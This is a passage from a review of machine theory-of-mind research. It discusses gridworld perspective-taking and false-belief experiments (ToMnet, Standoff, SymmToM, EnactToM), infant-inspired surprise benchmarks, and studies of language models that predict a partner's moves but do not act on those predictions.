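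Agents with an egocentric view and compass movement took safe food only 32.59% of the time. Labash and colleagues explain that these agents could see food straight ahead but didn't know which way they were facing, so they could not tell whether to go north or east. This is a navigation failure, and it is weak evidence of whether they had worked out what the dominant saw. Both percentages are needed because an agent that can't find its way to the food will also leave it alone when the dominant is watching, and so score well on those trials. Trials without a dominant would show how often each kind of agent can reach food at all.

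### Seeing or geometry

The successful agents didn't need to know anything about seeing. This gridworld has no obstacles, so a dominant with a 180-degree view sees whatever isn't behind it. When the dominant faces north, the agent only has to compare the food's row number with the dominant's to tell whether the food is safe. The task would be the same if the dominant were replaced by a sprinkler that ruined any food in front of it.

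The agents also trained for 20 million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each. For agents with an egocentric view, there are only 26,400 possible starts, so they had probably encountered almost every test case several times. Chimpanzees get no such training. Labash and colleagues therefore call their agents' ability "level 0" perspective taking, meaning Level 1 behavior after extensive training on the same task. They also say that the agents probably did not reconstruct the dominant's view. They answer the objection that the agents learned only to convert coordinates by arguing that mammals' brains make similar conversions, which they believe support basic perspective taking. That may be true, but an animal can use the conversion for many purposes besides the single one these agents had for it.

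Labash and colleagues trained a probe, a simple model that takes a network's activity as input, to detect whether the dominant saw the food. It did so reliably in three of the four kinds of agent. The probe may have found the intervening variable that Whiten proposed, or it may have picked up only whether the food was bad, since food that the dominant sees is always worth −1,000 points here. To separate the two, a researcher could add a signal that reverses the rewards in half of the episodes, making watched food good and unwatched food bad. If a single probe could still detect whether the dominant saw the food in both kinds of episode, the network would be representing something other than the food's value.

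The best control for the geometric rule is to place food in front of the dominant with a wall in between. During training, the agent should learn that walls block its own view, but never encounter one between the dominant and the food. An agent that has learned to avoid whatever is in front of the dominant will leave the food, while one that works out what the dominant can see will take it. Only the first few trials count, because after that the agent could learn a new rule from the rewards. The test also needs trials with a glass wall, in case the agent treats food next to any wall as safe, and trials with no dominant, in case an unfamiliar layout confuses it. The Standoff gridworld already has opaque and transparent gates that could serve as these walls.

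A gridworld version of the goggles test would use red and blue walls, one color opaque and the other transparent, with the colors swapped for half of the agents. Each agent would learn which color blocks its own view, then encounter a dominant agent behind a wall for the first time. If it took the food only when the wall was the opaque color, it would be applying its own experience to another agent. A skeptic could still call this a line-of-sight calculation from the dominant agent's position. Such a calculation would be enough for Level 1 perspective taking, which requires working out what another agent can see, but it wouldn't show that the agent has a concept of seeing as a mental state.

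## What another agent wrongly believes: false-belief tests in gridworlds

An agent that never saw where the food went is ignorant of its location, while one that saw it go into one box but missed its later move to another has a false belief. Neither is likely to go to the right box, so a competitor can often treat them alike. But predicting exactly what each will do takes different information.

### Ignorance and false belief

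An observer can predict an ignorant agent by taking its own picture of the world and leaving out what the agent doesn't know, so the picture is incomplete but still true. To predict a mistaken agent, the observer has to represent the object where the agent believes it is, while also keeping track of where it really is. Only false belief therefore requires a representation that conflicts with the world. A false belief also allows a more specific prediction. If Sally had never seen the ball, she might look anywhere, but since she saw it go into the basket, she will look there.

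A subject can pass some false-belief tests without distinguishing false belief from ignorance. A subordinate chimpanzee could pass the Misinformed condition, for example, by treating the dominant as merely uninformed. To exclude that possibility, a tester can ask where the other agent will go, as in the Sally-Anne test, or make the subject's best choice depend on where the other agent wrongly expects to find something.

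*SpatialToM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents explore rooms, has separate questions about which objects another agent has never seen and where that agent, with no evidence of a change, still believes an object to be. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), designers have produced false beliefs in gridworlds by varying the distance between an agent and its target, moving the target, or swapping the positions of objects.

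### How ToMnet predicts a mistaken agent

*Machine Theory of Mind* describes the best-known false-belief test in a gridworld, in which ToMnet predicts the behavior of other agents. These agents move around an 11 × 11 board with four colored objects, a subgoal and up to six walls. Each agent earns 1 point for reaching the subgoal and 1 for reaching its favorite object. Touching any of the four objects ends the episode, so an agent does best to visit the subgoal first, which the agents learned to do through reinforcement learning. They have a memory, and they see only the 5 × 5 block of tiles around them.

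When an agent reaches the subgoal, there is a 10% chance that the four objects instantly swap places. In this setting, an agent has a false belief if the swap happens out of its view and its next move is therefore the same as it would have been without the swap. It may then head for where its favorite object used to be.

ToMnet sees the whole board, including every exchange, but gets no direct information about an agent's preferences or field of view. It has three parts:

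1. The character net reads records of four of the agent's past episodes and condenses them into eight numbers. These can reflect lasting traits, such as which object the agent prefers.
2. The mental state net reads the current episode up to the present and produces a map with 32 numbers for each tile.
3. The prediction net takes both summaries and the current board. It predicts the agent's next move, which objects the agent will reach, and where it will spend its time from then on.

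Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three parts together by comparing the predictions with what the agents went on to do. For the false-belief tests, they trained on records of 40 agents and tested on records of 40 others. Each group of 40 consisted of ten trained networks in four versions, each version with a different favorite object.

Both summaries improve ToMnet's predictions. In an earlier experiment, some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. With neither summary, ToMnet assigned an average probability of 33% to the move an agent actually made, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible moves. The average was 42% with the character net alone, 38% with the mental state net alone, and 48% with both. These are geometric means, calculated from the reported losses on new agents.

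In their Sally-Anne test, Rabinowitz and colleagues forced an agent along a fixed path on which it saw its favorite object, a blue square, and then moved away to a subgoal. Once it got there, the objects either swapped places or stayed put. The length of the path determined whether the agent could still see the square's old position. A swap made the agent much less likely to turn back if it could see that the square had gone, and made no difference if it couldn't. ToMnet predicted both patterns, even though ToMnet's input included the swap in every case.

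The researchers also tested ToMnet on exchanges in randomly generated mazes. It correctly predicted that an exchange close to an agent would affect the agent's next move more than a distant one. But the agents' sight ended abruptly at two tiles, while ToMnet's predictions changed gradually with distance, so it overestimated the effect of exchanges the agents could not see. It correctly predicted that agents would eventually adjust their course after an exchange they had missed. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on agents with views from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 tiles, it inferred from past behavior roughly how far each one could see, though it hardly distinguished the two widest views.

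### What ToMnet may have learned instead

After a swap, the current board shows the blue square in its new place. To predict that the agent will go back to the old place, ToMnet must use the record of earlier steps. It therefore carries information that conflicts with the current board, and a system that represented only the agent's ignorance would not need that information.

The behavior-reading objection still applies. ToMnet may have learned that agents return to wherever their favorite object was when it last came within a certain distance of them. An agent in these mazes sees everything inside its window, even behind a wall, so distance alone determines what it has seen. As with the food competition that Labash and colleagues designed, walls that block sight would help to distinguish a rule about distance from an inference about what the agent has seen.

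ToMnet's predictions followed much the same pattern when it had never seen an exchange in training, so it can't have learned from examples how agents respond to exchanges. It could have learned that an agent's next move doesn't depend on objects the agent has never been near, which is true of short-sighted agents whether or not the objects move. Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly think that this kind of theory of mind can arise just from observing competent agents with limited views. They don't credit the network's design, which they call very simple.

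In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, as probabilities over the 121 tiles plus the possibility that the object was absent. These reports can distinguish ignorance from false belief, because an ignorant agent would spread its probability over many tiles, while a mistaken one would concentrate it on the wrong tile. ToMnet learned to predict the reports from the agents' movements alone, and its predictions reflected that agents with narrower views more often report false beliefs. But it needed the agents' actual reports as training labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method would scale, since people rarely get such direct access to what others believe.

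All these results concern a system that watches and predicts but doesn't act. As Labash and colleagues point out, ToMnet also saw the whole environment, so it never had to work out what another agent had seen from a limited view of its own.

### Standoff: two treats in five boxes

In competitive feeding tests, the subject's best choice depends on what its rival believes. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) uses a gridworld of the same name to generate far more versions of the test than anyone could run with chimpanzees.

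The player and its rival face each other across an 8 × 8 board with five boxes between them. They stay still while a large treat and a small one appear, one after the other, and go into boxes. Up to two swaps may happen between the placements or after them. A swap moves a treat to another box, sometimes by exchanging it with the other treat. The player sees every event, but an opaque wall sometimes blocks the rival's view. Then both choose a box. The boxes are closer to the rival, so if both choose the same one, the rival gets the treat. Curtains hide their movements from each other, so the player can't see where the rival goes before choosing.

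The rival is scripted to go to the box where it last saw the large treat, or to the small treat if it has never seen the large one. If it has seen neither, it goes to the nearest box. It acts as if nothing changed while its view was blocked. Michelson and colleagues call the rival misinformed when the location it has stored is out of date.

Their opening example shows why it isn't enough to ask whether the rival knows about the large treat:

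| Event | Rival's view | Box A | Box B | What the rival believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large treat goes into A | blocked | large | empty | nothing |
| The small treat goes into B | open | large | small | a small treat is in B |
| The treats trade places | blocked | small | large | a small treat is in B |

The rival doesn't know that there is a large treat, and it is wrong about where the small one is. These errors lead it to B, where it gets the large treat by accident, so the player should take the small treat from A. A player that reasoned only that the rival didn't know about the large treat would go to B and get nothing. To choose correctly, the player has to work out which box the rival thinks holds the small treat.

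Michelson and colleagues generated the trials by varying the number of placements and swaps, how many of them the rival sees, and the order in which they happen. This gives 296 orderings of events, and 47,040 trials when timing and the boxes that hold the treats also vary. The researchers sorted the trials into 18 groups by whether the rival has a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat (nine combinations) and whether it is present. In the groups without a rival, the label is what a rival would have believed if it had been there.

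The best choice in the nine groups with a rival follows from the script:

| Rival's belief about the large treat | About the small treat | Where the rival goes | Best choice for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | any | the large treat | small treat |
| false | any | a box without the large treat | large treat |
| none | true | the small treat | large treat |
| none | false | a box without the small treat | large treat, unless it is in that box |
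| none | none | the nearest box | large treat, unless it is in that box |

When the rival is wrong about the large treat, the player can take that treat without working out which box the rival has in mind. What the rival wrongly believes affects the best choice only in the fourth row, which includes the opening example. Michelson and colleagues write that most of the nine combinations have no single best size of treat, but under the rule they describe for the rival, the best size should vary only in the last two rows.

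### Three experiments with supervised models

The researchers used supervised learning for the 2024 experiments. A model received five successive pictures of the board and chose one of the five boxes, and the training procedure corrected it with the right answer. It never moved or collected a treat. The models were convolutional LSTMs, a version of the LSTM for pictures, and had no special component for representing beliefs. Standoff also supports reinforcement learning, and Michelson and colleagues designed the rewards for it in their 2022 description of the environment. With five boxes, for example, the large treat has to be worth more than five times as much as the small one, or always approaching the small treat could be a good strategy.

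In the first experiment, Michelson and colleagues trained models on all the trials without a rival, all those with one, or both sets. Every model reached at least 97% accuracy on the kinds of trial in its training set. This shows that such a network can fit the task, but not how. The researchers note that a model could succeed here by memorizing rules for particular situations. Training on both sets involved about 1.3 million examples, enough to go through all 47,040 trials 27 times. Some of the errors were unrelated to beliefs. For models trained without a rival, nine of the ten hardest tasks began with the two treats swapping places.

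In the second experiment, models trained on one group of trials at a time and did well on that group. But most of the models that had trained without a rival did poorly on other groups without a rival. Those trials don't test beliefs, since the right choice is always the large treat, so the models must have had trouble following the treat through unfamiliar sequences of events. The same trouble probably explains some of their failures when a rival was present, so a failure to transfer in Standoff isn't always a failure of theory of mind.

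Transfer was often better in one direction than in the other. In the most notable case, models were trained on a group with no rival present, where a rival would have had no belief about the large treat and a false belief about the small one. These models did well in several other groups, including two where a rival was present and had a false belief about the large treat. Models trained on the matching group with a rival present did not transfer in the same way. Michelson and colleagues find this puzzling because the two training groups contain identical swaps.

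Models trained without a rival may have transferred best because their right answer was always the large treat. They only had to learn to follow it, and they had more swaps than average to practice on. Following the large treat is also the right strategy against any rival that is wrong about that treat. When the training group includes a rival, the right answer is sometimes the small treat, so a model learns a more complicated rule. If this explanation is correct, the models that transferred best had learned nothing about rivals.

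Michelson and colleagues also compared their models with the chimpanzees that Hare and colleagues tested in 2001. The chimpanzees took account of what a rival had seen when there was one piece of food, but not when there were two. Michelson's team reasoned that if their models had similar difficulty with rivals informed about only one treat, training on mixed cases should transfer better to uniform cases (both beliefs true, both false or both missing) than the reverse. They found no such pattern, and transfer from uniform to mixed cases was better by an average of 10.2 percentage points (standard deviation 21.3). The comparison is loose because the models were trained on thousands of trials and the chimpanzees were not.

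In the third experiment, nine of the ten training sets combined all the trials without a rival with one group that had a rival. The tenth contained only the uniform cases, with and without a rival. One of the nine followed the preparation Penn and Povinelli proposed for animals, in which the subject first finds treats alone and then competes with a fully informed rival. Models trained this way did not generalize well to rivals that were ignorant or mistaken. Across the training sets, models were generally nearly perfect in groups where the best treat size was similar to that in training, and inaccurate elsewhere. Michelson and colleagues conclude that their models tend to learn shallow patterns. They criticize ToMnet on similar grounds, citing two later benchmarks on which its design did not generalize to unfamiliar kinds of test.

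The failure after training with informed rivals is hard to interpret. In that training set, every rival present took the large treat, so the rule "take the small treat if there is a rival" fits the examples as well as a rule about beliefs does, and it is simpler. A chimpanzee might still favor the rule about beliefs because of what it has learned from living with others. The network had no such background, and nothing in its training showed what a rival does when it hasn't seen a treat.

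Every model trained on other groups had difficulty when the rival had no belief about the large treat and a false one about the small treat. This is the only case in which the player needs to know what the rival falsely believes. The rival accidentally picks the best box in 34.5% of these trials, so a model that always took the large treat would be right about 65% of the time. To do much better, it would have to predict which wrong box the rival will choose. I think this group is the best test of false belief in Standoff, and high scores on the other groups are much weaker evidence.

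### Replacing one part of the solution at a time

When a network trained end to end fails, it is hard to tell which step went wrong. In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda therefore divided the Standoff problem into modules. Some detect where the treats are, whether an agent's view is blocked and whether a rival is present. Others combine this information into beliefs about where the treats ended up, and others choose a box. The player has one set of modules for itself and a matching set for simulating the rival.

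When every module follows a hand-written rule, the system gets every trial right. The researchers first replaced one module at a time with random outputs to check that each was necessary. When the player's own final decision was random, accuracy dropped to 20%, which is chance level with five boxes. In trials without a rival, random outputs for what the rival saw, believed or decided did not lower accuracy. On the most complex trials, accuracy was lowest when the output for whether the rival's view was blocked was random.

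They then replaced individual modules with small neural networks. The only training signal was whether the player finally chose the right box, so no module received the right answer to its own part of the problem. There were four training sets, each of which included the one before it:

| Training set | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Solo | trials without a rival |
| Informed | rivals that saw everything |
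| Simple | rivals that missed the large treat or both treats, and saw no swaps |
| Complex | all other rivals, including every mistaken one |

For each setting, the researchers trained 20 networks and tested the three with the lowest error on held-out trials of the kinds used in training. The module that locates treats for the player transferred well from every training set, while the module that judges whether the rival's view is blocked transferred worst. When this second module was trained on any of the three easier sets and combined with perfect versions of all the other modules, the system got only 40–52% of the complex trials right.

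The training sets explain part of this result. In Solo trials, the rival's view has no effect on the right answer. In Informed trials, the rival always sees everything, so a module that never reports a blocked view makes no mistakes. Neither set trains the module to recognize when a wall blocks the rival's view. The failure after Simple training is more informative, because those trials include rivals that missed something.

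The player's module for its own beliefs also scored only 88% on complex trials, although the Solo trials contain the same patterns of swaps. Michelson and colleagues suspect that combining learned modules with hand-written ones makes learning harder. So if one of the rival's modules scores below 100%, the cause may not be difficulty reasoning about others. The gap between 88% and 40–52% is large, but the two modules also do different jobs.

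Michelson and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a player can use what it learns about its own beliefs to work out someone else's. According to simulation theory in psychology, people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position. The infants and chimpanzees in the goggles experiments may have done something like this. To imitate it, the researchers used one network for both the player and the rival. In one version, the network learned from both roles. In another, it learned only from the player's own experience and was then applied to the rival. They compared both versions with separate networks for each role.

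Sharing didn't help the treat and belief modules generalize, and sharing the decision module or all the modules helped only marginally. None of the systems consistently did well on the complex trials.

One reason may be that the player had no relevant experience to share. It sees every event in Standoff, so it is never ignorant or mistaken, while its rival often is. To make up for this, the researchers blocked the player's view at random moments, with a probability that rose to 50% during training. They did this five times for each trial and combined the resulting beliefs, some of which contradicted each other. This improved the shared module that locates treats, but it didn't consistently help the other modules. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) lists another approach, in which the player swaps roles with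 the rival, but gives no results for it.

These experiments show that using the same network for both roles isn't enough, but they don't rule out learning about others from first-person experience, because they used simple networks without a memory of their own. Michelson and colleagues think recurrent networks or transformers would probably generalize better. They also cite a 2025 model by Quillien and Taylor-Davies, in which agents with limited resources do better by tracking what others know than what they believe. The model reproduces patterns from tests of primates and young children. A learner with similarly limited resources might gain little from representing false beliefs unless its rewards often depend on them.

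### Inferring beliefs from routes

In Standoff, a model can infer a rival's beliefs from what the rival saw, then predict where it will go. The system in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) instead infers an agent's beliefs and preferences from the routes it takes, then uses them to predict its next destination. Like ToMnet, the system observes and doesn't act.

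The simulated agents walk through a network of paths with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat, study or exercise. All the destinations are open, but an agent may believe that up to five are closed. Each agent has fixed preferences. It picks a category, then a destination in that category that it believes is open, and takes a fairly short route there. An agent can only believe that a destination is open or closed, so the simulation can't represent an agent that doesn't know. The simulator assigns the false beliefs, so agents don't acquire them by missing an event.

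The model uses ten of an agent's past routes to estimate the agent's preferences. It compares these with five recent routes to estimate the agent's beliefs, since an agent that has stopped going to a favorite café may think it is closed. During training, the model received the true beliefs and preferences as labels. The final part of the model predicts the destination from the estimated preferences, the estimated beliefs and the current route so far, so researchers can edit an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes. For comparison, Doering and colleagues used the same labels to train another model, which could also use everything else it had extracted from the past routes.

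The structured model and the comparison model were both tested on combinations of false beliefs that had not appeared in training. The structured model predicted the right destination 34.38% of the time after half the route and 51.87% after the whole route, compared with 28.47% and 43.61% for the comparison model. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. A planner that knew how the agents choose routes scored 33.96% halfway and 94.38% at the end, when the route includes the destination itself. The structured model's advantage may not be reliable, because in a separate set of training runs, tested on combinations of beliefs that had appeared in training, the comparison model averaged 25.3% and the structured one 19.6%.

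The model was much weaker at identifying false beliefs. It classified 76.1% of destinations correctly as believed open or closed, but agents believed only about 13.5% of destinations to be closed, so answering "open" every time would score about 86%. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of false beliefs a model finds with the share of its "closed" answers that are right. The model's F1 for false beliefs was 33.3% on validation data. Always answering "open" would score zero, as Doering and colleagues note, but always answering "closed" would score about 24%.

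The researchers attribute the low score largely to the rarity of false beliefs in the data. When they made false beliefs more common, F1 rose from about 39% on the original test set to 52%. But agents in the new data believed 29.8% of destinations to be closed, so always answering "closed" would now score about 46%. The model's lead over that strategy shrank from about 15 points to 6, which we wouldn't expect if it had become much better at recognizing false beliefs.

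Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point on the standard tests, whereas removing preferences lowered it substantially. Doering and colleagues think the belief component is valuable because its estimates can be edited. When they changed an agent's estimated belief so that its actual destination was "closed", the predicted probability of that destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. This change is in the right direction but far too small. The probability should have fallen to zero, because an agent in the simulation never goes to a place it believes is closed.

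## Predicting a belief and acting on it

When Doering and colleagues edited their model's estimate of an agent's belief, its prediction of where the agent would go hardly changed. So a system can contain information about a belief and make little use of it. Tests also differ in how much use they require. Suppose Ann leaves the milk in the fridge and goes out, and Ben moves it to a cupboard. A tester could look for three abilities in an observer of this scene:

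1. Noticing surprising behavior. If Ann comes back and walks straight to the cupboard, the observer registers that this is odd.
2. Stating the belief. When the tester asks where Ann thinks the milk is, the observer answers "in the fridge". This is literal theory of mind.
3. Acting on the belief. The observer needs Ann to bring the milk and can send her one message, so it tells her that the milk has moved. This is functional theory of mind.

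An agent can have one of these abilities without the next. A network trained to predict video of people returning to where they left things would make a large error when Ann went to the cupboard, but it couldn't answer a question about her. A language model might answer correctly and then use its one message to remind Ann to close the door. An agent can also act well without the other abilities, since one that announced every change to everyone would get its milk without working out what Ann believed.

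### Measuring surprise

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look. In the violation-of-expectation method, an infant watches several similar events during a familiarization phase. In the test phase, the infant sees an outcome that either fits those events or doesn't, and infants tend to look longer at one that doesn't. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach left for a ball instead of right for a bear. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although the leftward movement was familiar. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the same toy, wherever it was.

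*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapted such experiments for machines. A model watches eight familiarization trials, in which simple shapes move around a gridworld, and then a test trial. During familiarization in the preference task, the agent always goes to the same one of two objects, and that object stays in roughly the same place. The objects then trade places for the test. Surprise is the model's largest prediction error during the trial, and the model passes if surprise is higher when the agent goes to the old place than when the agent goes to the old object. Guessing would score 50%.

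The learned models trained on most of a set of 28,000 episodes. In some, an agent crossed the board to a single object, and in others it chose between two objects right beside it. The tests required the models to combine skills that the training episodes covered separately. Two of the models predicted the agent's next action and one predicted the next video frame, and all three had designs inspired by ToMnet. The last column shows a later model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

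| What the model should expect | Action model, simple network (%) | Action model, recurrent (%) | Video model, recurrent (%) | Bayesian model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents prefer objects, not places | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Different agents may have different preferences | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Agents settle for another object if they can't reach the preferred one | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
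| Agents take efficient routes | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
| Agents fetch a key only when they need it | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |

The score of 26.3% is more informative than the scores near 50%. That model did much worse than chance because it had learned that agents prefer a place. The recurrent models mostly expected the agent to go to whichever object was closer. Their high scores for efficient routes are also less impressive than they look, because these models expected an agent to become efficient even after it had taken pointless detours throughout familiarization. They scored only 50.1% and 56.5% on the trials that tested this.

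Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built into their model the assumption that each agent has preferences among objects, picks a goal and plans a route to it. The probability that an agent takes action a in situation s is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is minus the length of the route to the goal that starts with that action, and β is the agent's efficiency. If one of two moves gives a route two steps shorter, an agent with β = 1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose that move as the other. An agent with β = 0 moves at random.

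The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's likely goal, preferences and efficiency from the observed moves, a method called Bayesian inverse planning. If the model starts with no information about which of two objects an agent prefers, and the agent chooses the blue one in all of the first eight trials, the model should assign a 90% probability to blue on the ninth. A trial counts as surprising if the estimated goal or efficiency shifts sharply, or if no combination of goal and efficiency explains the movements well.

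*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar et al., 2021) uses 3D animations with ramps, walls and gaps. Some trials test whether a model can infer something it hasn't seen. An agent jumps while partly hidden behind a screen, which then falls. The jump makes sense if there is a wall behind the screen, but should be surprising if there is only empty floor or a wall with a doorway. Other trials test preferences, efficient movement, and whether a model can tell how much an agent wants something from the obstacles it is willing to cross.

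Individual people ranked 91% of the pairs of videos correctly. ToMnet-G, an extended version of ToMnet, scored 90%, and BIPaCK, which combines inverse planning with a physics simulator, scored 96%. When Shu and colleagues left one type of trial out of training and tested the models on it, ToMnet-G's score fell to 65% and BIPaCK's to 94%. On one such type, where the surprising agent passed through a wall, ToMnet-G was right 5% of the time, apparently because it had learned to predict nearly straight paths.

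The Bayesian models have much of what these tests measure built in, including the assumption that agents have objects as goals. Their scores show that such assumptions are enough to pass, but a network might still learn them from better training. In BIB, the learned models also had to interpret video frames, while the Bayesian model received the positions of everything directly. That advantage can't explain the result in AGENT, where both models received the true positions.

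Neither benchmark tests beliefs. Gandhi and colleagues say theirs covers only goals and preferences, and they suggest a benchmark for perceptions and beliefs as a next step.

### Rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always plays rock

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they measure only literal theory of mind, which they define broadly as predicting another agent's behavior, including its actions as well as its beliefs. Asking people to predict what someone will do is a reasonable test, because people normally use such predictions when they decide what to do themselves. A language model may predict correctly and still not use the prediction when it acts. Riemer and colleagues measure this use of predictions, which they call functional theory of mind, by regret, the reward that the best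 response to the partner would have earned minus the reward the model earned.

In Riemer and colleagues' simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A model that chooses at random averages 0 points per round when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 1 per round. They also calculated the regret of a program that plays the best reply to each of the model's predictions.

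| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based learner | 97.4 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7 | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7 | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but played almost as badly as a random player. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, played very well but predicted poorly. It may have repeated whichever move had just won, which requires no prediction. Its regret in the same game rose to 0.906 when its partners reacted to its moves, in the style of tit for tat.

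The high prediction scores also depend on the test format. Riemer and colleagues had the models continue a written record of the game, and after fifty rounds of "rock", another "rock" is the obvious continuation. When they instead asked Mixtral what the next move would be, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. Some of the gap between the models' predictions and their play therefore comes from the difference between continuing a pattern and answering a question.

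In a further experiment, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play, so it didn't have to predict anything. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, nearly three times that of the table-based learner, which had to discover the rules of the game by playing. They attribute this to the model's trouble reasoning over a long prompt. The model failed at choosing the right reply, so better theory of mind wouldn't fix the problem.

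One objection to Riemer and colleagues is that a model that plays each move a third of the time in rock, paper, scissors may be cautious rather than socially inept, since this is the equilibrium strategy and no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues concede that the strategy makes sense when every player is an ideally rational AI system, but point out that language models mostly deal with people and imperfect systems. Their results from the Battle of the Sexes, a cooperative game, are a stronger answer, because the two players do best by coordinating and have little reason to guard against exploitation. Mixtral predicted 97.3% of its partner's moves in this game, yet its regret was 2.055 per round, when it would have been 0.216 if the model had followed its predictions.

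However, low regret in these games isn't evidence of theory of mind in the usual sense. The table-based learner has no concept of another agent, and a partner that always plays rock has no beliefs worth tracking. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define theory of mind by what it achieves and don't require an internal model of anyone's mind. They measured adaptation to a partner. The language models they tested are also old by now, and the DeepSeek result already shows that the gap can reverse. But the criticism is still current, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it under the name "knowing-doing gap".

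### SymmToM: who knows what

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces SymmToM, a gridworld in which reward depends on what other agents know. Three or four agents each start with some pieces of information and try to collect the rest. Every turn, an agent can move one tile and say one piece that it knows. Only agents on neighboring tiles hear it, but all agents can see each other's positions. An agent may therefore see that two others have met without knowing what they told each other.

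An agent earns a point for each new piece of information it hears, and another for each listener it tells something new. Once it has collected every piece, it can step on its recharge base for a large bonus, which is 6 points in a game with three agents and three pieces. It then forgets everything it has learned from others and starts collecting again. An agent that keeps track of what others know can avoid telling them what they already know, and can seek out agents that have the pieces it lacks.

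Sclar and colleagues trained several kinds of agent by reinforcement learning. The basic kind has no memory, and another has a recurrent network. Three more keep a table of which agent knows which piece of information, but treat conversations they couldn't hear differently. The first assumes that the others exchanged nothing, the second assumes that each speaker said whatever the fewest listeners knew, and the third learns to estimate the probabilities. An "oracle" agent receives the true table. The researchers also wrote a script in which all agents walk to the center, take turns reciting what they know until they all know everything, visit their bases and return.

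| Setting | No memory | Recurrent memory | Best agent with a table | True table | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 6 × 6 tiles, 3 pieces | 40 | 39 | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| 3 agents, 6 × 6 tiles, 9 pieces | 15 | 18 | 34 | 41 | 58 |
| 4 agents, 12 × 12 tiles, 12 pieces | 14 | 16 | 16 | 33 | 99 |
| Average of all 12 settings | 23 | 24 | 34 | 45 | 64 |

The best agent with a table scored 42% more than the recurrent one on average, closing almost half the gap between the recurrent agent and the agents with the true table. This slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the best agent's score is the highest of three in each setting.

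Part of the gain also comes from the table's column for the agent's own knowledge, which the other two kinds of agent would have to remember by themselves or do without. An agent that doesn't know which pieces it has can't tell when to use its base. Testing a version with only that column would show how much of the gain comes from keeping track of others. Sclar and colleagues also wrote most of the rules for updating the table, so their agents mainly learned to use a record of others' knowledge, not to create one.

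The script makes the scores even harder to interpret. It needs no record of what other agents know, yet it beat the agents with the true table by a wide margin whenever there were more pieces than agents. It works because all the agents follow it and meet in the same place. Agents can therefore earn a high reward in SymmToM without theory of mind, and the learned agents' low scores partly reflect trouble with movement and coordination.

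Sclar and colleagues also ran separate tests in which they controlled the other agents, to see whether the tested agent would go to the right partner. Most agents failed most of these tests. In one, the tested agent should head for a partner that is on its way to a third agent, which is meant to require reasoning about what the partner thinks of that third agent. Success rates were between 69% and 76%. The agents without memory succeeded 74% of the time, almost the same as those with the true table, so this test doesn't detect the reasoning it was designed for.

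### EnactToM: household tasks with secrets

EnactToM, a benchmark that Juneja and colleagues released in May 2026, combines both kinds of test. It has 300 tasks set in a simulated house, nearly all for two or three agents controlled by language models. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In half of the tasks, agents have private goals as well as the shared one.

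Every task has a formal goal that can include knowledge as well as physical facts. If K_a(φ) means that agent a knows φ, then K_a(K_b(φ)) means that a knows that b knows φ. The number of nested K's is the task's depth, which goes up to three. To check that a task is solvable, a planning program searches for a sequence of moves and messages that reaches the goal. In this check, an agent learns a fact by seeing it or receiving a message about it, and each message uses up part of the sender's allowance. The researchers also had agents try each task with all the secrets revealed, and rejected the task if the agents failed. Without this trial, 51% of the tasks were physically impossible. In a manual check of 50 tasks, 49 had a valid depth.

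However, a task counts as completed once the physical part of its goal is true. The knowledge part only supplies the questions that the agents answer at the end, so a depth of three doesn't guarantee that completing the task takes three levels of reasoning.

The models' score of 0.0% on the hard tasks counts only tasks that a model completed in all three attempts, while their 45.0% on belief questions is a single-attempt average. The table gives single-attempt averages for both.

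| Model | Standard tasks completed (%) | Standard belief questions (%) | Hard tasks completed (%) | Hard belief questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
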